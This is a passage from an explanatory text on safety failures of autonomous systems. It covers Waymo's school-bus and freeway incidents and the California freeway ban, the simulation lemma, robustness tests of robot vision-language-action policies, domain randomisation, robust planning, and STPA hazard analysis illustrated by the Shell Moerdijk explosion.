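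In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. It noted that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). But the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while roughly 35 school weeks passed between the end of the update and the inquiry. At a constant weekly rate, about 80 per cent of the incidents would have come after the remedy. Even if the remedy had cut the rate by 70 per cent, slightly more than half would have. The later incidents therefore show that the repair was incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate.

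Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. Citations are an imperfect measure because they depend on somebody recording the car, but school buses are common enough to test a repair quickly. In January 2026 the company's safety chief said its cars encountered them thousands of times a week, according to Education Week (2026). At 2,000 encounters a week, Waymo would reach 4,500 in a little over two weeks. If the cars handled all of them correctly, Waymo could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,500.

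Freeway closures probably take longer to test, because a car presumably encounters fewer of them and their layouts vary. They also produce failures in clusters. The thirteen entries in the spring happened on only three days, and cars running the same software may all misread the same row of cones. Waymo's fleet may therefore go for weeks without a failure because it hasn't encountered the kind of closure that causes one. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), Waymo also extended its California service across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August. This expansion probably exposed its cars to unfamiliar roads.

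The June remedy was also narrower than the problem. A list of planned construction doesn't include a traffic break that police begin without notice, and software that looks for construction zones may find none there. Cones, a ramp sign, a zigzagging patrol car and an officer's hand can all mean that the way ahead is closed. If engineers add a rule for each signal only after an incident, the next unfamiliar signal may lead to another. A broader category of closed road would help, but the software would still need to learn which signals indicate a closure. The remedy's narrowness does not explain why the three cars on Route 101 entered construction of the kind the June update addressed.

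Waymo had expected difficulties of this sort. According to Baron, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, told reporters before the freeway launch that construction and police activity could be different there. The software still did not handle all of these situations correctly.

### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. The DMV cited the incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280 and the seven entries in May, and noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action.

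Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The order applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the order "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", as quoted by WPXI. Both the ban and Waymo's wider suspension were still in force when the company announced the two recalls on 20 November.

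### Low crash rates and repeated failures

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers, but it gives no percentages from those analyses.

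*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company also had many more cars on the road. The analysis compares Waymo with its own past, so it is better evidence that Waymo is improving than that it is safer than human drivers. Together, these sources make it likely that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate, but estimates of the difference rely mainly on the company's figures.

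A low average can hide a serious weakness in one condition, because that condition may account for very few miles:

Average crash rate = Σ (share of miles in a condition) × (crash rate in that condition)

Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 1 in ordinary driving. In closed freeway lanes, the robotaxis have 100 per million miles, but only 1 mile in 10,000 is in such a lane. Their average is then 1.01 crashes per million miles, still about 75 per cent below the human rate. Completely removing this weakness would lower the average by only 1 per cent.

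On the same assumed figures, a lack of collisions in closed lanes is weak reassurance. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, by NHTSA's count. If 200 of those miles were in closed lanes, they would lead to about one crash a year, and the chance of no crash in any six-week period would be 89 per cent.

Crash statistics also omit most of the incidents in these recalls. A car that passes a stopped school bus or drives through a construction site without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crash. The danger falls mainly on particular people, such as children getting off a bus and workers who believe the lane beside them is closed. To judge that danger, a regulator would need to know how often cars fail when they encounter a closure. Waymo's June filing reports the thirteen times its cars entered a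 construction zone, but not how many closures they handled correctly.

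## When the agent mispredicts what its actions will do

A robot can identify an object correctly and still be wrong about what will happen when it picks the object up. Suppose engineers train a two-fingered gripper in a simulator to lift half-litre bottles that weigh 4.9 newtons each. The simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.5, so each finger can support a weight equal to half the force it presses with. To lift a bottle, each finger therefore has to press with at least 4.9 newtons. After training, each presses with 6 newtons, which leaves some margin.

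The first real bottle is wet, and its friction coefficient is 0.3. When each finger presses with 6 newtons, the two fingers can support only 3.6 newtons of weight, so the bottle slides out. A dry bottle that weighed 7 newtons would fall too. In both cases the error is in *P̂*, the robot's rule for predicting what an action will do.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how far an error in *P̂* can distort an agent's expectations. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *g*ᵗ, where the discount *g* is slightly below 1. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent will earn from that state on. It cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *g*), which is 100 when *g* is 0.99.

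Let *e* be the largest total variation distance between *P* and *P̂*, meaning the largest share of probability that *P̂* assigns to the wrong next states. If a real bottle slips once in 1,000 steps and the simulated one never slips, *e* is 0.001. Write *V* for the true value of the policy, *V̂* for its value according to the model, and *r* for the reward, which the agent knows:

V(s) = r + g × Σ P(s′) V(s′)

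V̂(s) = r + g × Σ P̂(s′) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives two terms:

V(s) − V̂(s) = g × Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V̂(s′) + g × Σ P(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first term is the cost of misjudging the next step. A share *e* of the probability is in the wrong place, and the values of two states differ by at most 1 ÷ (1 − *g*), so this term is at most *g* × *e* ÷ (1 − *g*). The second term is the value error one step later, reduced by the discount. If *D* is the largest value error in any state, then:

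D ≤ g × e ÷ (1 − g) + g × D, so D ≤ g × e ÷ (1 − g)²

With *g* at 0.99, an error of 0.001 allows the agent to misjudge its prospects by up to 9.9 out of a possible 100. An error of 0.01 allows it to be off by up to 99, nearly the whole range, which makes the bound almost useless.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the bound grows so fast. The derivation lets the model misplace a fresh share *e* of the probability at every step, and over a long run these shares add up to more than the whole. They instead track the probability on which the model and reality still agree, which after *t* steps is at least (1 − *e*)ᵗ. If the model has the rewards right, the value error is then at most:

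1 ÷ (1 − g) − 1 ÷ (1 − g × (1 − e))

| Transition error *e* | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions, because the error is this large in the following case. Suppose the gripper earns a reward of 1 for every step in which it holds the bottle, and a dropped bottle shatters. The simulated bottle never slips, but the real one slips once in 1,000 steps. The policy's value is then 100 in the simulator and 91 in reality.

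Most errors do less damage than this. If the gripper could pick up the dropped bottle and lost only one step, the same *e* of 0.001 would cause a loss of about 0.1 instead of 9. The lemma also uses the largest error across all states, including those the agent never enters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy reaches inside the model, though with a constant twice as large. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that the general bound can hardly be improved, so progress has to come from training simulators differently.

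### Planning selects the model's errors

The lemma compares one policy in two worlds, but an agent usually searches for the policy that looks best in its model. Lobel and Parr show that searching this way can double the loss, because the agent may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it chooses. With *e* at 0.001 and *g* at 0.99, the chosen policy could fall short of the best by up to 18.

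The search also favours overrated plans. Suppose an agent compares ten equally good plans, and its model misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the agent picks the plan with the highest score, and that plan is overrated by about 1.5 on average. With 100 plans the figure is 2.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2, so the more plans the agent compares, the further its chosen plan tends to fall short of the prediction.

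The agent loses nothing in that example, because all the plans are equally good. Suppose instead that it has one familiar plan that it knows is worth exactly 1, and nine unfamiliar plans that are each worth 0 but that it estimates with the same errors as before. At least one of the nine will look better than the familiar plan 79 per cent of the time. A planner that compares thousands of ways to swing a bottle will likewise tend to choose one that depends on friction the real bottle lacks.

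Rescoring the winning plan in a second model would remove this bias if the two models' errors were independent. But two simulators that use the same friction table share any errors in it, so they would overrate the same plan.

### Robot policies in altered simulations

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. These models often have no separate *P̂* that an engineer could inspect. Their learned knowledge of what movements do is part of the mapping from images to actions, and moving the camera can spoil that mapping even though the physics of the arm hasn't changed.

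LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, is a standard test for these models. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for differences in object positions too small to see. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models on tasks altered in seven ways, including the camera's viewpoint, the lighting, the layout of objects and the arm's starting pose. The table gives success rates for three of the models that did well on the original tasks.

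| Model | Original (%) | Camera (%) | Starting pose (%) | Lighting (%) | Layout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were large. The camera could move to twice its original distance or swing up to 75 degrees around the scene. The lighting results are also partly due to a second camera on the robot's wrist. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts.

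The layout scores are misleadingly high because they combine two kinds of change. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target had moved. When Zhou and colleagues moved only the target, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once it was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and the newer π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing altogether, the arm still reached for its usual spot, much as the warehouse robot reached for shelf 14.

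Both teams conclude that the models had largely memorised movements, and their tests with altered instructions support this. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement. Fei and colleagues named a different object in the same scene, and success fell almost to zero because the arm usually reached for the original one.

Models from 2026 do better on some of these changes. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six open models on LIBERO-Plus and found average success of 95 per cent under changed lighting, but only 58 per cent under camera changes and 60 per cent under changes to the robot. The most robust of the six ranked below several others on the original tasks, so a high score on the standard tasks is a poor guide to robustness. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2 per cent for changed starting poses, compared with about 50 per cent for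 the best of Fei and colleagues' ten models. Its designers trained it only on the standard demonstrations and gave more weight to prediction errors that depend on the robot's own actions. It still scored 60.9 per cent with a changed camera and 58.4 per cent with a changed layout.

Policies can also be more sensitive to the movement of one camera than another. In another simulation, *RoboLab* (2026), policies tolerated a 500-fold change in light intensity and some movement of the outside camera, but usually succeeded only when the wrist camera stayed close to its normal position.

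LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO are good evidence that learned policies depend on the geometry of their training scenes. They do not vary weight or friction, so they don't test how well those policies handle different physics and would not reveal the problem with the wet bottle.

### Robot policies on real robots

Real-robot trials are slower and therefore smaller. *OA-WAM* (2026) describes 480 runs under altered conditions, with three policies and 20 attempts per policy in each condition. In the camera test, the researchers either shifted the outside camera sideways and turned it by 15 degrees, or raised it and tilted it by 10 degrees. The software kept using the camera's old position in its calculations, so its internal model no longer matched the physical setup. The paper's own policy dropped from 19 successes in 20 attempts to 15 on one task and from 20 to 14 on another, while the two comparison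 policies lost 35 to 50 percentage points. With 20 attempts, 15 successes are compatible with a true rate between 53 and 89 per cent, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports 200 runs on a real robot arm, with two policies, two tasks and ten attempts in each condition. In one condition, the researchers moved the target a short way and put a different object in its place. Both policies did much worse, which suggests that the reliance on remembered positions also occurs outside simulation.

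Training on several camera views helps with some tasks more than others. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a policy to produce consistent actions from different views of the same scene, then tested it with camera positions it had not seen in training. The policy closed a laptop lid in all 30 attempts. On a task with a headphone stand, which needs fine alignment, it succeeded in only 14 of 30 attempts, compared with 5 of 30 for ordinary training on mixed views.

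### Measuring the real system

The most direct remedy is to measure the quantities that the simulator gets wrong, which engineers call system identification. The gripper could hold a bottle at 6 newtons while an instrument pulls on it with gradually increasing force. If the bottle starts to slide at 3.6 newtons, the friction coefficient is 3.6 ÷ (2 × 6), or 0.3. The engineers then put this value into the simulator, retrain and find that the gripper needs at least 8.2 newtons.

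The measurement has to separate the possible causes. If the robot detects only that a bottle slipped at a grip force of 6 newtons, it cannot tell whether the bottle is slippery or heavy. A 4.9-newton bottle with a friction coefficient of 0.3 needs the same grip force as an 8.2-newton bottle with a coefficient of 0.5, but an engineer who recorded the wrong explanation would mispredict how far the arm sags under the load.

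Measuring a scene's geometry has become much easier. In *RoboSnap*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) build a simulated scene from a single photograph. They replayed recorded movements of a real arm in five reconstructed scenes, and the simulated arm picked up and moved the right object in all five, compared with two for an earlier method. But a photograph does not show how heavy or slippery an object is, and real demonstrations remained useful. Of the training data mixtures they tried, the one with 60 per cent real demonstrations performed best on average.

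System identification assumes that the quantities don't change after they are measured and that the simulator's equations have the right form. No single friction coefficient describes a bottle that becomes more slippery as condensation forms.

### Randomising the simulator

If engineers don't know the friction coefficient, or expect it to vary, they can train the robot in many simulators with different values. This is domain randomisation. Let *ξ* stand for the simulator's settings and *p*(*ξ*) for the distribution from which the engineers draw them. Training then minimises an average:

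Training loss = average of loss(policy, ξ), with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

The engineers choose a range for each setting, draw a value from it at the start of every practice attempt, and train a single policy on all the attempts. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption behind this, which is that the real world should look like one more case within the randomised range.

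One study tested which settings are worth randomising when a robot model is trained only in simulation. It trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, randomising different settings in different training runs, and tested the results in more than 10,000 attempts on a real two-armed robot. The averages below cover all five tasks on the real robot.

| Settings randomised in training | Average real success (%) |
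|---|---|
| None | 7.2 |
| Distracting objects | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.9 |
| Background | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 20.8 |
| Table height | 26.6 |
| All five | 37.8 |

Varying the table height and camera position helped most. Both change which movement is correct for a given image, whereas a new tablecloth changes only how the scene looks. Changing the camera position at every frame, instead of once per attempt, added another 3 to 8 points, depending on the task.

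Even with everything randomised, the robot failed more often than it succeeded overall, and simulation predicted real-world success better for some tasks than for others. The policy stacked bowls in 65 per cent of attempts in unfamiliar simulated scenes and 63 per cent on the real robot. For hitting a block with a hammer, the figures were 49 and 11.5 per cent. The simulated changes apparently left out something that matters for hammering but not for stacking bowls.

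Jin and colleagues also distorted gravity, friction and bounciness in the simulator. Realistic physics improved real-world performance, but by less than realistic images did. This difference may depend on the tasks, since pressing a bell requires little knowledge of friction.

In a separate comparison, with a modified version of the model, trial-and-error practice in the simulator raised average real-world success from 5.6 to 33.4 per cent without randomisation, and to 42.8 per cent with it. Such practice could be expected to exploit the simulator's errors, as planning does, but it most likely helped here because the starting policy had only copied successful demonstrations and had never practised recovering from its own mistakes.

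Fei and colleagues tried a similar remedy on LIBERO-Plus by retraining a model on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. The success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera was changed, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent when the starting pose was changed. The training and the test used the same kinds of change, so the camera result shows how much randomisation can help when engineers have correctly guessed which conditions will vary.

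Even a wide enough range doesn't guarantee a grip that holds every bottle, because training minimises the average loss across simulators. Suppose the friction coefficient varies evenly between 0.2 and 0.6. A grip of 8.2 newtons holds the bottle in three quarters of the simulators, and holding it in all of them takes 12.3 newtons. If a harder squeeze damages some bottles, the grip with the best average may be one that always drops the wettest ones.

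### Optimising for the worst case in a set

Engineers who cannot accept that can specify a set *U* of possible transition rules and look for the policy whose worst result within the set is best:

max over policies π of [ min over P in U of V(π, P) ]

Decision theorists call this a robust Markov decision process. For each policy, the inner step finds the rule in *U* that gives the lowest value. The outer step picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Like the formula for loss under attack, this one ignores how likely the worst case is, but it protects against the engineers' ignorance.

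Planning for the worst case can make a robot grip much harder than it usually needs to, or not act at all. Suppose *U* covers friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.6 and weights from 3 to 7 newtons. The heaviest, most slippery bottle needs a grip of 17.5 newtons, more than three times what the ordinary bottle needs. If a thin plastic bottle collapses at 15 newtons, no grip force works for every case in *U*, and leaving such bottles alone may score best under the formula.

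How much caution lowers the average score also depends on how often the bad case occurs. Suppose a quick, light grip earns 10 points for a dry bottle and nothing for a wet one, while a slow, firm grip earns 6 for either. The max-min rule chooses the firm grip. If only 1 bottle in 20 is wet, the light grip would average 9.5, which is 3.5 points more per bottle than the firm grip. If the light grip instead loses 100 points by dropping a wet bottle, its average falls to 4.5, and the firm grip has both the better average and the better worst case.

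The usual algorithms make the policy even more cautious because, to keep the calculation manageable, they let the worst case differ from one state to the next. The policy then prepares for a bottle that is heavy whenever the arm lifts it and light whenever the arm sets it down, even though a real bottle weighs the same in both cases.

The guarantee holds only if the true rule lies inside *U*. A larger set is more likely to contain the rule, but it makes the policy more conservative.

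### Adapting during use

A robot can also correct *P̂* while it works. Suppose the gripper can detect when a bottle starts to slide, and the robot has the bottle's correct weight, 4.9 newtons. The gripper starts with a force of 6 newtons and tightens by 10% each time it detects movement. The wet bottle stops sliding after four steps, at 8.8 newtons. It was still sliding at 8.0, so the friction coefficient must be between 0.28 and 0.31, and the gripper can start the next wet bottle with a suitable grip.

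Adaptation doesn't require engineers to list the possible values in advance, but it assumes that the robot can observe its mistakes and survive them. Four small slips in the robot's grip are harmless if its fingers tighten quickly enough, but a robot that detects a wet floor by sliding into a shelf adapts too late to prevent the collision.

Learning also works only if conditions change slowly compared with how fast the agent learns. Suppose the gripper cannot sense a bottle slipping, so it sets its grip from the average friction of the last 20 bottles, with the same margin as before. If the supply switches from dry bottles to wet ones, the gripper will drop 14 before its grip is firm enough. Averaging over the last two bottles would reduce that to two, but a single bad measurement could then shift the estimate halfway to a wrong value.

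### A language-model agent that revises its rules

*EvoBelief* applies the same idea to a language-model agent. The language model never changes, but a separate program stores rules about the environment in the form "under this condition, this action has this result". When a result contradicts the agent's prediction, the program proposes a new rule, which at first does not affect the agent's actions. In most of the tests, the rule had to hold for at least two different objects in two separate episodes before the agent could rely on it. If a counterexample appears later, the program narrows the rule to the cases that its evidence still supports, suspends it or retires it.

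In ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, an agent without learned rules tried to cool a mug at a countertop using a fridge across the kitchen. It predicted that the mug would become cool, but nothing happened, and the agent did not recover within its 50 permitted decisions. The agent with EvoBelief had already learned from experience with bread and lettuce that cooling works only at the open fridge. It walked there first and finished the task in ten decisions. Across 134 tasks, learned rules raised the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.5 to 66.4 per cent. The gain was smaller, from 57.5 to 68.7 per cent, when both agents could also look up what had happened in earlier episodes.

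The test of revision uses MiniGrid, a simple grid world, because ALFWorld's rules never change. The agent has 24 steps to find the right key, unlock a door, and lift a box in the room beyond. After 20 episodes, a different key starts to open the door, and the agent isn't told. Two of the three versions also add an odd requirement, such as closing the door again before lifting the box.

| Version | Without learned rules, before → after the switch (%) | EvoBelief, before → after the switch (%) |
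|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0 → 0 | 61.7 → 95.0 |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed push | 1.7 → 0 | 78.3 → 81.7 |
| Control version | 48.3 → 50.0 | 83.3 → 78.3 |

The zeros mainly show that the language model's expectations were wrong for these odd worlds from the start. The comparison before and after the switch is better evidence that the program revised its rule. Once the old key failed, the program dropped the rule, tested the other keys and confirmed a replacement. The first version improved after the switch because the agent had spent many of its early episodes on experiments. Without those experiments, success fell to the level of an agent with no learned rules.

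EvoBelief assumes that the new behaviour fits a rule of the same form and lasts long enough for the agent to confirm it, but sets no numerical range for the change. In the tests, the key switched once and then stayed the same for 20 episodes. If it had switched every second episode, a rule that needs support from two episodes would often have been out of date by the time the agent could use it. The tests took place in text, where trying the wrong key wastes only a few steps. The researchers expect that physical settings would need statistical tests, because the same action may succeed once and fail the next time. They also expect that experiments that could do lasting damage would need either firm risk limits or human approval.

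## Finding hidden assumptions before deployment

The two-fingered gripper worked as specified but dropped the wet bottle because the specified friction coefficient, 0.5, came from dry bottles. A bench test would have confirmed that each finger pressed with 6 newtons, and a check of the simulator would have confirmed that it used the specified coefficient. Testers who only check a system against its specification won't discover that the specification is wrong about the world.

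### Why tests of single parts miss these failures

A car-hire company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device worked, but when customers took the cars on a ferry, the boat's motion triggered it, and the disabled cars blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe this case in their handbook on hazard analysis and ask which component failed.

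They also describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its software allowed the thrust reversers, which slow the plane, to deploy only when switches registered weight on the wheels. This rule depended on the assumption that a plane on the runway presses firmly on its wheels. The plane touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches did not activate. The pilots assumed that the reversers would always work after landing, so they raised engine power to stop sooner. This sped the plane up, and it hit a highway embankment.

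Engineers can find an object's weight by weighing its parts separately, because a part weighs the same alone as in the whole. Leveson and Thomas argue that safety can't be assessed one part at a time when the parts affect one another through feedback. For example, a test of an aircraft's thrust reversers alone would not include a pilot who adds power because the reversers haven't opened.

### The four steps of STPA

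Leveson's hazard-analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. The example here is a warehouse robot about to enter aisle C, which its internal model marks as empty.

First, stakeholders list the losses they want to prevent. In the warehouse, these might be an injury to a worker, damage to goods and late orders. Analysts then list the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. One hazard is that the robot is moving too close to a person to stop in time. The handbook advises against naming a component at this stage, because "camera failure" would focus analysts on a broken camera and lead them to overlook a working camera that faces a stack of cartons. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person.

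The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, called the control structure, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. A supervisor instructs the fleet software, which assigns orders to the robot's driving software, which commands the wheels. The diagram alone can expose a flaw, such as a missing feedback arrow where the fleet software sends robots into aisles but receives no information about where people are.

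In the third step, analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* gives four ways this can happen, and the table shows these for driving into the aisle.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example in aisle C |
|---|---|
| The controller gives the command and this causes a hazard | The robot drives in while a worker is there |
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The robot waits outside and blocks a fire exit |
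| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot drives in before the gates lock |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The robot keeps driving after someone steps in |

In the fourth step, analysts ask why each of these might happen. The robot might enter an occupied aisle because its last observation is out of date, because cartons hide the worker, or because its software labels a kneeling worker as a box. Analysts also look for cases in which a correct command produces the wrong result. For instance, the robot may brake early enough to stop on a dry floor but slide on a waxed one.

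### From scenarios to requirements

The robot takes longer to stop on the waxed floor, so it has to detect people from farther away. If it travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared on wax, it needs 2.55 metres and 3.2 seconds to stop. A worker who walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 4.8 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to detect a person, standing or kneeling, at least 7.4 metres away. Where it can see only 3 metres, it has to slow to about 0.7 metres per second.

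Suppose someone enters the aisle every ten minutes on average. If the company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that a person has entered since the robot last looked, the robot must have looked within the last 0.6 seconds. But a 30-metre aisle takes 20 seconds to cross, and the chance that someone enters in that time is 3.3 per cent. The robot therefore has to keep looking as it drives, rather than check only at the entrance.

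The company could also require the robot to get permission before entering an aisle. The gates at both ends lock, the robot checks that the aisle is empty, and then the fleet software lets it in. If the robot checked before the gates locked, a worker could enter after the check. People inside must still be able to get out, so opening a gate from the inside has to stop the robot. The robot also has to stop if it loses contact with the gates.

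These requirements contain assumptions of their own, including the braking rate on wax, the workers' walking speed and the absence of gaps between the shelves. If the company changes its cleaning product, the 7.4 metres may no longer be enough.

### Moerdijk and the test from 1977

Shell's safety case for the reactor at Moerdijk depended on the assumption that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. That assumption came from a 1977 test, which, according to the Dutch engineering society KIVI, was done at 130°C with the catalyst then in use.

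Later studies relied on that result without repeating the test. Leveson's analysis, which draws on the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, describes a 1997 design review that considered failures during production but not during heating. When Shell tested a new catalyst in 1999 and 2000, it again focused on normal production. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its process, and the catalyst then contained considerably more hexavalent chromium compounds. The safety information sheet listed the new composition but did not mark it as a change. In its 2014 risk screening, Shell Moerdijk assumed that the new catalyst behaved like the old one and ran no laboratory tests.

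Shell also had a warning in 2010, when a plant of the same design in Nanhai, China, had a runaway reaction while heating up. The operators there suspected ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak. Although the temperature had gone hundreds of degrees above the design limit for the Moerdijk reactors, nobody re-examined whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst.

Because everyone thought heating was harmless, the work instructions also left out the limits that made it safer. The catalyst pellets needed at least six hours of circulating liquid to become properly wet, but the operators began heating after about 45 minutes. The designers had specified a rise of 30°C per hour, but the instructions didn't include that figure, and the staff agreed on 50°C. Dry patches in the catalyst overheated and the reaction ran away. In about two minutes the pressure rose from 7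 bar to at least 93 bar, and the reactor burst. The explosion injured two people, and in 2019 a court fined Shell €2.5 million for it and a later chemical leak (DutchNews.nl, *Shell fined €2.5m over blast and leak at Moerdijk plant*, 2019).

In *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, Marsh (2023) lists the supplier's poor communication and the missing retest among the root causes. A Shell safety engineer later explained that the company had left the reaction out of its test programme because it considered the liquid inert. According to KIVI, one lesson Shell drew was to let outsiders help review such programmes.

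### Assumptions as indicators

Shell Moerdijk measured process safety mainly by counting leaks. Managers concluded from a large drop in leaks that the plant was getting safer, but a leak count contains no information about what a new catalyst will do.

Leveson proposes basing indicators on the assumptions in the hazard analysis. At Moerdijk, this would have meant comparing each catalyst delivery with the one tested in 1977 and repeating the test if the composition had changed. For the warehouse, the company could record each assumption, what would show that it no longer holds, and the planned response.

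| Assumption | What to watch in service | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can brake at 0.5 m/s² or better | Braking measured at every stop | Lower the speed limit |
| People enter only through the gates | Sightings of people while the gates are locked | Close the aisle to robots |
| The camera detects a kneeling person at 7.4 m | A monthly trial with a dummy | Lower the speed limit and repair or retrain |
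| Workers walk no faster than 1.5 m/s | Walking speeds in camera footage | Recalculate the detection distance |

A robot's poor braking in an empty aisle is a warning that engineers can act on before anyone gets hurt. Some assumptions can be checked without measurement, by requiring a review whenever a relevant change is planned. Hakuto-R's builder changed the landing site after the design review. If engineers had recorded that the altimeter's rejection rule assumed the terrain of the original route, they would have had a reason to check the rule again. These warning signs and reviews complement statistical alarms, which compare sensor readings with the agent's predictions while it works.

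The method depends on someone writing the assumption down. According to Leveson, engineers and managers at Moerdijk considered an ethylbenzene explosion unimaginable, and people rarely record a belief they can't imagine being wrong. Someone must also have the time and authority to act on the indicator. Shell Moerdijk had the sheet with the new composition but didn't notice the change.

### The fertiliser-plant comparison

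Chemical companies more often use an older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through a design section by section and asks what would happen if a quantity such as flow or pressure differed from its intended value. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison of the two methods by Kamran Jamal and colleagues and considers it the most scientific so far.

An experienced HAZOP team analysed a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant before it went into service and produced 436 actions, many of them about alarms, interlocks and conditions such as "no flow". The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the team had not identified the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down.

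A separate team, which didn't know about the fire and had only information from before the plant opened, then applied STPA. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. The STPA team also found missing logic in the automatic controls, missing feedback and conflicting commands, and only its results included the causes and remedies that people at the plant had learned from the fire. The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time.

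The blinding is a strength, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The researchers ran the trial at a plant where HAZOP had already missed the cause of an incident, so HAZOP could not outperform STPA on that incident. Suppose the two methods are equally good and each independently misses one incident in ten. At plants chosen because HAZOP missed something, STPA would find the cause nine times in ten. The result is better evidence for using STPA as a second check than for replacing HAZOP. Leveson's account also gives no count of STPA's recommendations to compare with the 436, so it doesn't show how many of them were unnecessary. A fairer trial would apply both methods to many new plants and wait to see which incidents occurred.

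### How far to trust the method

The people who report STPA's successes are often the people who developed it. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas state that in "all of these evaluations" STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. They cite presentations at MIT workshops on the method. Leveson is more cautious in her 2026 article, where she writes that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist. The article's reference for the fertiliser study is garbled but appears to list Thomas among the researchers. Peper's *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (2017) compares STPA with standard assessments of manufacturing workplaces, but this thesis also comes from MIT.

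The results of STPA depend on who does the analysis. Thomas (2020) says in *Introduction to STPA* that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Leveson objects that many published comparisons set expert HAZOP teams against STPA novices. The complaint is reasonable, but it makes STPA hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any poor result on the team. Researchers could avoid this by agreeing on the teams' qualifications before they start.

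STPA also doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur. That is an advantage when nobody has good figures, but a company with 400 scenarios and money to fix 50 still has to choose. It can rank them by the severity of the loss, though this may put an unlikely injury ahead of a likely one. STPA doesn't guarantee a complete list of scenarios either. Leveson's analysis of Moerdijk drew on the accident report, so it can't show whether an STPA team in 1997 would have questioned the catalyst.

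### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

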